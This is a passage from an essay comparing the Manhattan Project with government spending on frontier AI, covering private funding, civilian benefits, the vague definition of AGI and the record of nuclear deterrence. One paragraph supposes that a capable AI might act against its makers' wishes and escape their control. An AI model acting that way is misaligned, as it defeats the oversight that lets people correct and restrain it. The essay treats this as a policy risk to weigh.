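The Manhattan Project was a government monopoly, and the work would have stopped if Roosevelt had cancelled it. Private companies, however, would keep building frontier AI without public money, so an end date for state spending would stop only the government's part in the race.

AI also has civilian uses that bombs lack. A government can give up warheads without losing trade, but one that limited AI might lose new medicines and a good deal of economic growth. Restraint therefore means giving up more with AI, though these benefits also justify much AI spending without an emergency.

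The physicists also had a clear goal, a bomb that exploded, and they reached it on 16 July 1945. People disagree about what counts as AGI, so officials could always say that they had not quite reached it. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because the government was building a weapon hundreds of times more powerful within a few years of reaching its goal.

The biggest difference between the bomb and frontier AI is that a warhead does not act on its own. Once physicists had calculated that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, the remaining danger came mostly from human decisions and accidents. A highly capable AI might act against its makers' wishes while doing the job they built it for. Walzer imagines a computer that would automatically launch America's missiles in reply to an attack, and he argues that its designers and the leaders who ordered it would still be responsible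 for the deaths. Unlike that launch, an AI's escape from control would not be planned, but a government that had been repeatedly warned of the risk could hardly treat it as bad luck.

Finally, nuclear deterrence may have worked. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years but never went to war with each other, and many historians give the bomb some of the credit. If they are right, spending that looked reckless in 1950 may have helped prevent a third world war, and a defender of AI spending can hope that it will do the same.

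That hope should be modest. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Sagan would keep deterrence for now, but he compares relying on it to walking across thin ice, since getting this far does not prove that the ice will hold. People can look back on the Cold War as a success only because nobody launched the missiles, so the record was bound to look reassuring.

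The Cold War is also better evidence for keeping up with China, and for protecting the weapons that already deter it, than for trying to win the AGI race, as American officials describe their policy. If deterrence kept the peace, it did so because neither side could disarm the other, and each had submarines that would survive any attack. A crash programme for AGI aims to escape that balance by gaining a lead that no rival could answer.
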